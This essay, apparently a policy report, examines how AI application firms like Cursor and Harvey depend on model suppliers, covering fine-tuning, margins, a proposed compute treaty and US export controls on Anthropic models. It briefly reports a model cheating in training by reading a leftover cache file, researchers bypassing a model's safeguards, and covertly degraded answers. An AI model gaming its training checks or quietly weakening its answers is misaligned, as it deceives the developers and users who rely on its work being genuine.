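Cursor built Composer 2, released in March 2026, on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi has 1.04 trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token, so it takes less compute to run than its size suggests. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor chose it after testing candidate models on programming knowledge, keeping track of a program's state and predicting Cursor's own code, and after considering how efficiently they ran.

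The first stage was continued pretraining, in which the model practised predicting text, mostly code. Cursor used passages of up to 32,000 tokens for most of this stage, then extended them to 256,000 so that the model could work with large programs. To check that the stage was worthwhile, its researchers gave a smaller model three different amounts of this training, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each version. The versions that were better at predicting code also did better after the reinforcement learning.

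In that second stage, the model attempts each task several times, and training adjusts its weights to favour the more successful attempts. Cursor ran the tasks in simulated sessions with the same tools as its product. It rewarded clear communication and good coding style as well as correct code, and penalised long-winded solutions.

For Composer 2.5, released in May, Cursor started from the same Kimi model but used 25 times as many artificial tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one method for making them, in which an AI agent removes a feature from a working program, the model has to rebuild it, and the program's existing tests check the result. The model sometimes cheated. In one case, it found a leftover cache file and used it to work out part of the code it was supposed to rewrite.

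Cursor reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on the harder tasks in CursorBench, a test Cursor made from its own engineers' work. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 61.6% at its default setting and 64.8% at maximum effort, and GPT-5.5 scored between 59.2% and 64.3%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public test, Composer 2.5 matched Opus 4.7 at about 69%, but GPT-5.5 reached 82.7%. Composer was therefore close to the best models at some kinds of programming and well behind at others, and it came closest to matching both rivals on the test Cursor designed.

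Cursor says that 85% of the computing behind Composer 2.5 went into its own additional training. Goel and Rollet conclude from this that the model is over 85% Cursor's own work, which doesn't follow. The other 15% produced a model that could already read, write and program, and without it Cursor would have had nothing to improve. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor didn't mention Moonshot's Kimi at the Composer 2 launch and confirmed the connection only after users had spotted it. Moonshot was happy with the arrangement, and said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that Cursor used Kimi through a hosting company, Fireworks, under an authorised commercial partnership.

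Larkfield could not do all this through the fine-tuning suppliers usually offer. Cursor retrained the whole model and changed how it worked over hundreds of steps, which requires the weights or a host that gives a customer almost as much freedom. Cursor also had many developers using its product all day, which Moonshot lacked. It tests new versions of Composer on them and uses their reactions as a training signal, sometimes releasing several improved versions in a day. Larkfield's adjusters could provide the same kind of signal about claims.

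### A buyer with its own computers

Composer made Cursor less dependent on Anthropic, but Cursor couldn't get enough chips to develop the model much further. In April 2026, Cursor said in a statement quoted by Asianet Newsable that its training had been "bottlenecked by compute". SpaceX had spare computing capacity and had acquired a frontier developer, xAI, in February.

That month Cursor gave SpaceX an option to buy it for $60 billion in stock. If the purchase fell through, SpaceX would owe Cursor a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion worth of computing, according to the share-offering document that Goel and Rollet cite. Cursor was therefore assured of a large amount of computing whether or not it was sold. SpaceX announced the purchase in June and completed it on 14 August.

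Fortune (2026) found in the same document that Cursor had $2.7 billion in cash and about $550 million in liabilities at the end of its financial year, so it was not about to run out of money. 鲍 writes that Cursor had repeatedly struggled to raise funds, but The Next Web's *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official, days after its record IPO* reports that Cursor was about to close a $2 billion round at a $50 billion valuation. The Next Web's account fits the balance sheet better. Still, $2 billion would cover little frontier training. Anthropic pays SpaceX $15 billion a year for computing, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*.

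When the sale closed, Cursor (2026) said that it would have access to the world's largest fleet of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. It was already working with SpaceX on a much larger model, which they planned to train from scratch with ten times the computing on Colossus 2, a data centre equivalent to a million of Nvidia's H100 chips. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that SpaceX's AI computing capacity had grown from 0.4 to 1.4 gigawatts in a year, but that its AI division made an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the latest quarter. Cursor now relies on an owner that has to keep financing those losses, instead of on a supplier that competed with it.

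In return, SpaceX got Cursor's customers and data. Elon Musk had already said that Grok, xAI's model, improved significantly after training on a lot of Cursor data.

The sale also led OpenAI to plan to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November, because of its new owner, SpaceX. OpenAI extended the deadline that day, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. SpaceX had renamed Cursor to Grok Build that week. The agreement covers OpenAI's newest models and adds limits on how SpaceX may use their answers. OpenAI attributes the agreement to technical progress by the two companies.

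Money may have helped too. A news digest on the jobs site Simplify cited unnamed people familiar with the matter who said OpenAI had expected Cursor to bring in more than $1 billion a year. Truell played down the loss, saying OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of user traffic. An OpenAI executive replied that traffic is a poor measure of revenue or value.

Anthropic has even more reason to stay on good terms with Cursor's owner, SpaceX, because SpaceX supplies computers that Claude runs on. Their computing contract lasts until May 2029, but The Next Web reports that it has a 90-day termination clause. SpaceX can therefore threaten to withdraw those computers, whereas Cursor as an independent company could only threaten to take its business elsewhere.

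### Thin margins elsewhere

Few application businesses will find a buyer like SpaceX, but many have costs similar to Cursor's. Bessemer, a venture capital firm, studied 20 fast-growing AI companies and found an average gross margin of about 25%, compared with about 70% for mature cloud software. The companies were trying to grow quickly, so they may have given away more free use than they would in a settled market.

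Perplexity, an AI search company, announced a margin of about 60% for 2024. The Information later reported that Perplexity had recorded about $33 million of computing and network costs, mostly for free and trial users, as research and development. With those costs included, the margin was negative.

Wu Xiankun, founder of the Chinese office-software company Kuse, told 祝 that he deliberately slowed its growth because each free trial cost him several dollars, and that he got its margin only slightly above zero. He said he has seen margins from −200% to 10% at similar companies. These figures are one founder's unaudited observations.

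The video business is the closest comparison with a joint project. Seedance 2.0 became so dominant among video models that its supplier could charge about one yuan per second of video, with little discount for volume. Application businesses that paid this price normally made a gross margin of about 30% on paying users, 祝 reports, and hardly any had a positive margin after counting free trials and promotions. They were also competing with one another for customers at the time, so the supplier's price wasn't the only reason for their low margins. But the case suggests that a dominant supplier can take most of the money and still leave its customers in business.

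Model prices have generally been falling. *A Change in AI Strategy* (2026), by the venture capitalist Tunguz, uses data from the payments company Ramp to estimate that they fell 41% between July and early October 2026, while token use rose 50%. This would reduce total spending by about 11%. Part of the price drop probably comes from customers switching to smaller models, but OpenAI also cut the price of one model, Luna, by more than 80% to win customers.

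A flat subscription can still lose money after token prices fall. The middle user in the table would cost $23.60 after a 41% price cut, still more than the $20 subscription. If that user's usage also rose by 50%, the cost would be $35.40. Competitors get the same price cut and may pass it on to their customers.

Cheap models can also make an application unnecessary. The founder of a thesis-writing tool told 祝 that in 2023 each paper cost at most 0.2 yuan to generate and sold for about 70 yuan. Then the Kimi and DeepSeek chatbots began writing long texts cheaply or for free, and the tool's revenue eventually fell to zero.

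### Which exits a treaty would close

A joint project would remove rival suppliers at the frontier and the competitive pressure that produced OpenAI's price cut. Companies could still compete below the training limit. Tunguz reports that frontier models' share of tokens fell from 53% in August to the mid-40s, so more than half of current use may not need the best model available. Larkfield could send routine claims to a cheap permitted model and pay the project only for difficult ones. However, the project could restrict both the frontier research that today's small models benefit from and their developers' ability to train them on larger models' answers.

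Open-weight models like Kimi might survive too. MacAskill's draft treaty requires approval for training runs above 10^27 FLOP. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. By that rule, training Kimi K2.5 took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming 30 trillion training tokens. If that was 15% of the compute behind Composer 2.5, the total was about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The larger model that Cursor planned with SpaceX would need ten times as much, or about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, still below the treaty's threshold.

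So the draft would probably have allowed all the training that Cursor has described. But Composer was useful because it came close to the best models Cursor's customers could buy. The project could keep improving its models above the limit while everyone else stayed below it, and it could lower the limit as algorithms improved. Better training methods would let outsiders do more with the same amount of computing, but the gap between their models and the project's could still grow until customers no longer accepted the substitute. Hadshar and Davidson suggest a duty to sell older weights, which would help by giving Larkfield a newer starting point each time the project advanced.

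A buyer with its own computers would be worth less to Larkfield. At full use, a million H100s could reach 10^27 operations in about 12 days, though in practice it might take a month. The buyer could still train smaller models and run permitted ones for customers, which would help with costs. But SpaceX was buying Cursor to improve its chance of catching Anthropic and OpenAI, and a treaty that ended that race would make Cursor's data much less valuable to it. The buyer with the best use for Larkfield's settled claims might then be the project's contractor, the company Larkfield would be trying to escape.

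## Harvey and fine-tuning a model it did not own

Cursor could retrain Kimi because it had the weights. Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, started in a position closer to Larkfield's. It worked with OpenAI to specialise one of OpenAI's models, and lawyers strongly preferred the result to GPT-4. But general models soon scored higher than Harvey's specialised software on Harvey's own test, and in 2026 Harvey trained an open-weight model instead.

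### Ten billion tokens of case law

Winston Weinberg, a lawyer, and Gabe Pereyra, an AI researcher, founded Harvey in 2022. According to 新智元's *叛变！OpenAI亲儿子竟然选了Kimi K3* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, OpenAI's start-up fund led Harvey's first investment round, so the company began on unusually good terms with its supplier.

Harvey wanted a model that could answer a client's question fully, with citations. OpenAI's *Harvey*, a customer story, explains that the company first tried the fine-tuning OpenAI sold to everyone. It also tried retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents and passes them to the model with the question. Retrieval could answer simple questions about unfamiliar areas of law, but Weinberg said most attorneys needed help with a harder task, finding cases that support an argument.

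Harvey and OpenAI then built a custom model. They started with case law from Delaware, expanded to the whole United States, and added the equivalent of 10 billion tokens. OpenAI describes custom training as changing key steps of the training process, which customers of its ordinary fine-tuning service could not do. Harvey's lawyers explained how legal research works, and OpenAI's researchers explained what they could adjust.

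Attorneys at ten of the largest law firms then compared the model's answers with GPT-4's answers to the same questions. They preferred the custom model 97% of the time, usually because its answers were longer and covered more of the relevant cases. OpenAI reports an 83% increase in factual responses, but doesn't define a factual response or give the number of questions. It also doesn't say whether GPT-4 could look up cases during the test, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from training.

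### Overtaken on its own test

In 2024 Harvey published BigLaw Bench, a set of legal tasks with marking criteria. Harvey reported that its assistant models, which were separate from the case-law model, produced 74% of a lawyer-quality answer, while the leading general models scored about 60%.

The lead didn't last. Harvey (2025) found that seven models, three of them not from OpenAI, outperformed the system it had originally tested. Harvey ran the seven models inside its own software, so a law firm that bought one directly might not do as well. Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) is stronger evidence because it reports scores for the base models alone. Those scores had risen to 90%, above the 74% that Harvey's specialised models once achieved.

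Harvey responded by adding models from Anthropic and Google, which it had found were good at different things. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, drafted well but had trouble with the rules on hearsay evidence. Small differences add up when an AI agent does a job in several steps. A model that gets 80% of the work right at each of three steps completes only about half of it overall.

Having several suppliers also gave Harvey bargaining power. Grupen (2026), in *Why Harvey is Multi-Model by Design*, writes that Harvey bars every supplier from keeping customer data, letting humans review it, or training models on it. Grupen attributes Harvey's ability to enforce these terms to its relationships with several providers. Larkfield would have to get the same promises from a supplier it could not threaten to leave.

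### A bill that grew faster than revenue

In March 2026 Harvey updated its AI agents, and customers began using them much more. Harvey's gross margin fell from about 50% at the start of the year to −50% by June, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights*. The figures come from an unnamed source. Harvey declined to comment on them but said its token use had grown twentyfold during the year.

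Other figures make a loss of this kind plausible. 新智元 puts Harvey's use at 13 trillion tokens a month. *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports Weinberg's statement in September that annual recurring revenue had passed $400 million. Together, these figures imply about $2.60 of revenue per million tokens. At GPT-5.4's list prices, with ten tokens of input for each token of output, a million tokens would cost about $3.60. Harvey probably got discounts and sent easy work to cheaper models, but it could not have made money if it had paid these list prices for all its tokens.

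On 20 August Harvey announced Tenet, a model it had built on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3. Bloomberg's sources said Harvey's gross margin turned positive after the launch "and other changes" to how the company used AI. The other changes may have mattered more, because Tenet was probably not handling most customer requests by September. Harvey calls it a research preview and says it has yet to move the work into production.

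Harvey hasn't become independent either. Constantin reports that Anthropic showed investors a slide about start-ups training their own models, with a reminder that Harvey still needed Anthropic's Opus for its hardest tasks. Matt Kraning, a partner at Menlo Ventures, warns in *Стартапы устали платить за чужой ИИ* (Darth Sahara, 2026) that a company's own model may often give it only the appearance of independence. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, but Kraning seems to be right about the hardest work.

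### How fine-tuning changes a model

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples. Larkfield would collect several thousand claim files, each with the letter that a good adjuster wrote in reply. During training, the model predicts each letter one token at a time, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the adjuster's actual next token more likely. After many examples, the model picks up the adjusters' format, tone, habits and mistakes.

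Reinforcement learning requires tasks and a way to grade attempts at them, but not example answers. Harvey used about 1,750 tasks to train Tenet. Each had a short request written as if by a law-firm partner, a folder of client documents, and an average of 50 pass-or-fail criteria. The model attempted each task eight times, searching the folder and drafting a document, and an attempt could take more than 1,000 turns. Another open-weight model, Kimi 2.6, graded the results. The score combined the share of criteria met and the number of legal issues solved, with a bonus for a perfect answer.

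The training software then compares attempts at the same task. Suppose four attempts meet 20, 30, 30 and 40 of the 50 criteria. The average is 30, so training makes the choices in the best attempt more likely and those in the worst less likely. The other two attempts have little effect. When attempts were equally good, Harvey also favoured those that used fewer tokens, which lowers the cost of running the model later.

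Either method can store its changes in an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. One layer of a large model might contain a grid W of 10,000 by 10,000 weights, or 100 million numbers. The software leaves W unchanged and trains two narrow grids, B (10,000 by 64) and A (64 by 10,000). Multiplied together, they give a correction for every weight in W, but they contain only 1.28 million numbers. The layer then turns an input x into Wx + BAx. Harvey used adapters of this width, called rank 64, throughout Kimi K3. Training took two months on about 150 of Nvidia's B300 chips.

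An adapter corrects one particular set of weights. It won't fit a model with a different structure, and it might load on an updated model with the same structure but work badly.

| Arrangement | What the customer keeps | What the supplier sees | What the customer loses when the base model retires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning on the supplier's service | Its examples and its own test questions | All the examples, and later the live requests | The tuned model, though the examples can train another |
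| Reinforcement learning on the supplier's service | Its tasks, documents and marking criteria | All of these, plus every attempt and score | The tuned model, though the tasks can train another if they are still hard enough |
| Adapter on the supplier's computers | Usually only the right to send it requests | The adapter, the training data and the live requests | The adapter's usefulness, even if the customer owns it |
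| Adapter for weights the customer has downloaded | The adapter and the base model | Nothing, unless the supplier also hosts the model | Nothing at once, but the model falls behind newer ones |

Harvey's results suggest that fine-tuning helps most with narrow jobs. On Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, a test of long assignments, Tenet met every criterion on roughly 19% of tasks, 9 percentage points more than plain Kimi K3. On a related test of contract work, the difference was 2 points, or one task out of 50, so Harvey's claim to the best score on that test means little.

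Narrower models did better in Harvey's own tests. For due diligence, in which lawyers search thousands of documents for risks before a merger, Harvey fine-tuned an open-weight model called GLM-5.2. Fine-tuning raised the share of criteria the model met from 46.1% to 60.1%, while no general model that Harvey tried exceeded 43.8%. Another version, for extracting facts from large batches of documents, cost about a tenth as much as the strongest alternatives and gave slightly better answers and much better citations.

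### What the leading developers still let customers tune

OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers can't start new training jobs, according to OpenAI's list of retirements. Tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base model. It will retire GPT-4.1 on 14 January, so a customer who tuned it on the last possible day could use the result for little more than a week.

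OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires less. It announced GPT-4.1's retirement three months ahead and cites neither safety nor compliance in its list of retirements. It recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, but customers will have no self-service way to fine-tune it by then. A neutrality rule would not prevent this, because OpenAI is treating all its self-service customers alike.

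Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, is more generous. Its June 2026 schedule lets customers run their tuned versions of GPT-4.1 until October 2027, a year after it retires the base model. In May 2026 it also began offering reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, but only to customers it approves. A second host can therefore protect a fine-tuner from the developer's timetable, if the developer's licence allows it.

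Anthropic has offered less access to fine-tuning. In June 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed only one Claude model that customers could tune on Amazon's cloud, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described the service at its opening as the only fully managed way to fine-tune Claude.

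Google offers more models for tuning. StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026) reports that in June customers could tune Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the older 2.5 models. Earlier, one customer had asked on Google's developer forum, in *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, what to do about a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro that was already serving users. At the time, Google planned to shut that model down on 17 June and did not yet let customers tune any successor.

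None of these services covers its developer's most capable model. A company therefore has to choose between fine-tuning a weaker model and using the best one without fine-tuning, and each new release makes the weaker one less attractive.

Suppliers' rules on competing models restrict fine-tuners too. The leading developers have generally forbidden customers to use a model's answers to train a competing model, and OpenAI cited a breach of its terms when it moved to drop Cursor. A fine-tuned model can become a competitor when the supplier enters its market. 新智元 reports that OpenAI has hired Jason Boehmig, who founded the contract-software company Ironclad, to run a legal business, and that Anthropic has released a document-review tool for lawyers. A legal model that seemed not to compete with either company in 2024 might do so now. Harvey avoided one possible dispute by using Kimi rather than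 a closed model to grade Tenet's work, though it says it chose Kimi for quality and efficiency.

### What a better model makes worthless

Harvey most obviously lost its lead in general skill. Its specialised models led by about 14 points in 2024, but ordinary models improved by 30 points within two years. Any advantage from reasoning better than the base model is temporary if the supplier is also working to improve reasoning, with far more computing power.

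Prompts, the written instructions a company gives a model, lose value in a similar way. Harvey said in 2025 that adding a new model to its product had become much less work, because better models could do basic legal reasoning without special prompting. Better models saved its competitors the same effort.

The software around a model can also stop helping when the model changes. When Harvey ran a legal test called APEX Agents in its own software instead of the test's standard set-up, Kimi K3's score rose from 58.8% to 67.5% without any training. Anthropic's Fable 5 gained 7.7%, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol lost 4.2%. A thin interface built to make up for one model's weaknesses may get in the way of the next one, and the business may then have little left, like the thesis-writing tool that lost its revenue to free chatbots.

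Even Tenet's base model aged quickly. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and announced an improved version, K3.1 Pro, in October, about two months after Tenet's launch. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected K3.1 Pro to become the best open-weight model. Harvey can keep running Tenet indefinitely, but to benefit from Moonshot's improvements it would have to test its adapter on the new model and probably train again. It would still have its tasks and marking criteria.

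### What lasts, and who owns it

Private data should give a longer-lasting advantage, because a supplier can't train on documents it has never seen. Harvey tested this with an artificial law firm whose files came to about 100 million tokens. It trained a small open-weight model to study the files in advance. The model then met over 15% more criteria with 58% fewer tokens, and came close to the best general models at a tenth of their cost per question. Organising public information can also help. In another Harvey test, evaluators preferred its Australian system to GPT-5 with web search 72% of the time. However, a competitor could collect the same Australian law more easily than a firm's old case files, which exist only inside the firm.

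Those files belong to the law firms. Harvey trained Tenet on public legal material, artificial tasks and work by experts hired through companies such as Mercor, and used no customer data. One of Harvey's stated goals is to help law firms build and own specialised models. This is good for the law firms, but Harvey doesn't own the asset that a new base model is least likely to devalue. Larkfield would have the same problem if its insurers owned the settled claims.

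Harvey does own its integration with customers' systems. Sacra's *Implementation beats model training in legal AI* points out that Harvey works inside Microsoft Word and connects to iManage and NetDocuments, where firms store their files. Former lawyers on its staff help firms set this up. Sacra notes that Harvey's annual revenue tripled, from $50 million to $150 million, in the 11 months to November 2025, after it had dropped its custom model. Demand for legal AI was growing fast anyway, so integration may not explain all of the growth, but dropping the custom model clearly didn't drive customers away.

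Customer relations seem durable as well. By September 2026 Harvey had more than 3,000 customers, and in October the large law firm Latham & Watkins announced that it would work with Harvey to develop tools for setting up investment funds. A rival firm, Kirkland & Ellis, had already chosen Palantir for a similar project (Lewallen, 2026, *Latham teams up with Harvey to develop AI fund formation tools*). Law firms evidently want a partner that will work closely with them, but they have several to choose from, and a contractor hired for a joint project could become another.

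Professional liability protects the law firm's business more than its software supplier's. A lawyer who signs a document is responsible for it, whichever model drafted it. Since Tenet still failed at least one criterion on about four-fifths of the long assignments, somebody has to check its work. Harvey could gain an advantage by agreeing to cover some of the losses from its software's mistakes. It would need good records of how often the software fails, and it is unclear how much extra customers would pay.

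### Terms to ask of a monopolist

Three months' notice would be too short for Larkfield. Harvey's research effort for Tenet took about six months, including two for the main training run, and a claims company would also have to test the new model with its customers. A year would be reasonable if the project made the successor available for fine-tuning at the start. Otherwise Larkfield would spend the year waiting, like the Gemini customer. Larkfield also needs a right to fine-tune, since a project could close the service to everyone, as OpenAI is doing.

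Larkfield should be able to export everything it put into the training, including its examples, tasks, marking criteria and test results, in a format that other software can read. OpenAI's customers have already had to move such material because OpenAI scheduled Evals, its service for testing models, to shut down on 30 November 2026. The project might object to exporting its model's answers, because they could help someone train an unauthorised copy. It could reasonably let Larkfield use those answers only to tune the project's later models, while letting it use its own documents and its adjusters' corrections however it likes.

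Confidentiality is harder to maintain with fine-tuning than with ordinary requests. A supplier can delete a request after answering it, but it has to store training data at least until training ends, and the tuned model may retain some of the information. Harvey's experiment with the artificial law firm deliberately put the firm's knowledge into the weights. The contract should therefore protect the adapter as strictly as the original files, and keep both away from anyone who develops products for the project or its contractor.

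Owning the adapter would be of little use by itself. Microsoft lets customers copy a tuned model between regions and subscriptions, but only within that customer's account on Microsoft's cloud. Even if Larkfield could download the adapter, it could not use it without the project's base model. Larkfield needs the project to run the adapter at the normal price for as long as the base model is in service, and on reserved machines for a period afterwards. OpenAI already says some developers may be able to buy such capacity for retired models. The project should also have no right to copy the adapter, sell it or use it to improve its own products. If Larkfield is sold, the adapter and the right to run it should pass to the buyer without needing the project's consent.

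## Government limits on access to Fable 5 and Mythos

Even a contract with all these terms would give Larkfield little protection against a government. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Most customers could fall back on a slightly older model. A joint project might restrict access more often, because governments would run it and safety would be its main purpose.

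### From Project Glasswing to the June order

Anthropic began limiting access before the government did. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It did not plan to sell the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, that would use it to check important software, along with more than 40 other organisations. On 2 June Anthropic announced places for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which first had to meet its security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

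Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners got access to it.

Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which draws on a copy that Bloomberg saw, reports that he required a government licence before Anthropic gave any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States. Americans could legally have kept using both models, but the order took effect at once and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off access to both for everyone. Its other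 models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal powers Lutnick relied on. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach a foreign military-intelligence service. Lutnick gave no facts in support of either. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. Officials also worried that some partners using Mythos were too close to China, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

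The two models came back at different times:

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | On general sale | Available to a few vetted partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Back for more than 100 US institutions |
| 30 June | Controls end | Controls end |
| 1 July | Back on Anthropic's own services, with other cloud hosts to follow | Back for the approved US institutions, with talks continuing about other partners |

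Lutnick withdrew the controls in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised the government early access to its most capable future models, along with staff and computing capacity to test them.

Some accounts give different dates. Mayer Brown puts Lutnick's two letters a week apart, but they were two weeks apart. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey) dates the end of the order to 1 July, but that is when Fable 5 returned. It also says European organisations got Mythos 5 on 2 June, a week before Anthropic released it, but Anthropic's 2 June announcement was about Mythos Preview. The order didn't name Mythos Preview, so partners who still had it could presumably keep using it.

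### What customers could switch to

Legion, a start-up that builds litigation software on Claude, sued the US government on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). In its complaint, summarised in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion described Fable 5 as "integral to building and operating its platform". Legion also claimed that every day without the model made it less likely to survive. This claim is hard to accept in full, since Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. But Legion had employees in Canada, so it could not have complied with the order just by proving that it was American. The government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued.

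The easiest substitute for Fable 5 was Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous model. Anthropic product manager Dianne Na Penn told Goldman (2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*) that Fable 5 performed 10 to 20 points better than Opus 4.8 and other frontier models. A business that had launched a product on Fable 5 would notice a drop of that size, but most products had been running on weaker models a few days earlier.

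Customers could also try OpenAI, but Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI had to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. For a few days in late June, an ordinary business could not buy the newest model from either company. A second supplier protects a customer from a commercial cut-off like Windsurf's, but it helps less when the same government can restrict both suppliers.

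Foreign customers had more reason to worry than American ones. On 2 June, Anthropic had admitted organisations including the European Union's cybersecurity agency and NATO to Glasswing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department blocked their access to Anthropic's newest model. When Mythos 5 became available again on 26 June, only American institutions could use it. Cyber Security News, in *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, reports that more than 80 security executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. The European Commission warned that the restrictions should not be discriminatory.

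Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey conclude that mid-sized countries should build frontier models together, because a partnership could guarantee its members access to its own models. That guarantee would help member governments, but it would help Larkfield only if it also covered companies. A firm in a non-member country would be in the same position as Europe in June.

The legal reasoning behind the order could also outlast it. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software in the cloud is not an export if the customer doesn't receive the underlying technology. The June letter treated API access as an export. Under that reasoning, the United States could require a licence for every foreign application business that sends requests to an American model, whatever its contract says.

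### Approving customers one at a time

Glasswing is an example of staged release, in which a developer supplies a new model to a few vetted customers, watches how they use it, and then admits more. RUSI traces the practice to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it feared people would use it for propaganda. The US government now takes part too, through a voluntary scheme set up by an executive order of 2 June 2026. Developers may show the government a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose the first customers.

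Staged release can do a lot of good. Within two months, Glasswing's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models in 6 to 12 months, so the partners had a head start on fixing those flaws before attackers could find them as easily.

The people who choose the first customers also gain a lot of commercial power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) makes this point about security companies, which now compete partly on access to the best models. The same could happen in claims software. If the joint project approved Larkfield's main competitor in March and Larkfield in June, the competitor could spend the spring signing insurers to three-year contracts. Larkfield would then have equal access to the model but far fewer customers to sell to.

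RUSI accepts that there are good reasons for different levels of access, but asks who sets the levels, on what published criteria, and what an excluded customer can do. Anthropic partly answered these questions in October 2026, when it opened three levels of access to its most capable models, for which security teams can apply. An application process is fairer than an invitation, particularly if the supplier has to reply by a deadline and explain a refusal.

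### A weaker model for outsiders

A supplier can also give everyone access but limit what the model will do. When Fable 5's filters detect a risky cybersecurity request, they block it, notify the user and pass it to Opus 4.8. Anthropic deliberately set the filters to catch many harmless requests too, and the new filter it added in June catches more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

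Fable 5 originally had another limit. If someone asked for help building frontier AI models, Anthropic's safeguards made the answer less useful without telling the user. Goldman reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that Anthropic's own researchers could still use the model for this work. Anthropic apologised and made the limit visible, and two days after the launch it corrected its *System Card* (2026), the document that describes the model's safety testing.

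A joint project would almost certainly have a similar limit, since helping outsiders train frontier models would defeat its purpose. But the limit might also affect Larkfield's engineers when they train a small, permitted model to sort claims. If the limit were hidden, the engineers would get poor advice and might blame themselves.

An auditor could easily miss it too. The audit that Besanson and Celani propose measures response times, errors and refusals, and a deliberately mediocre answer changes none of these. If 0.03% of all traffic is affected, a sample of 10,000 ordinary requests would include only about three affected ones, even though the affected traffic could be most of one small company's requests. To detect it, the auditor would have to send requests on the restricted subject and compare the quality of the answers with those the supplier's own staff get.

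Developers may not face these limits themselves. 龙's *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？* summarises a report in The Information that Anthropic and OpenAI need not weaken their models in the same way when they use them in their own products.

Anthropic's security scanner shows how a sound safety limit can help the supplier. On 21 August Anthropic began running Claude Security, which checks a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs, on Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is safe because someone who receives only a list of suggested repairs has much less chance of steering the model towards an attack than someone who can type anything into it. This is a good argument, and it applies equally to a competitor's scanner that works the same way. Anthropic accepted that and was working with partners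 to put Mythos 5 in their products, but on 21 August those products were still "coming soon".

The delay may have been innocent, since Anthropic knows how its own product works and has to check how each partner would prevent misuse. Still, until the partners' products were ready, a business without its own access to Mythos 5 apparently had to buy such a scan from Anthropic. Anthropic also charged only for the tokens used, so a competitor that paid for the same tokens would have to charge more to cover its own costs.

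### Was the order justified?

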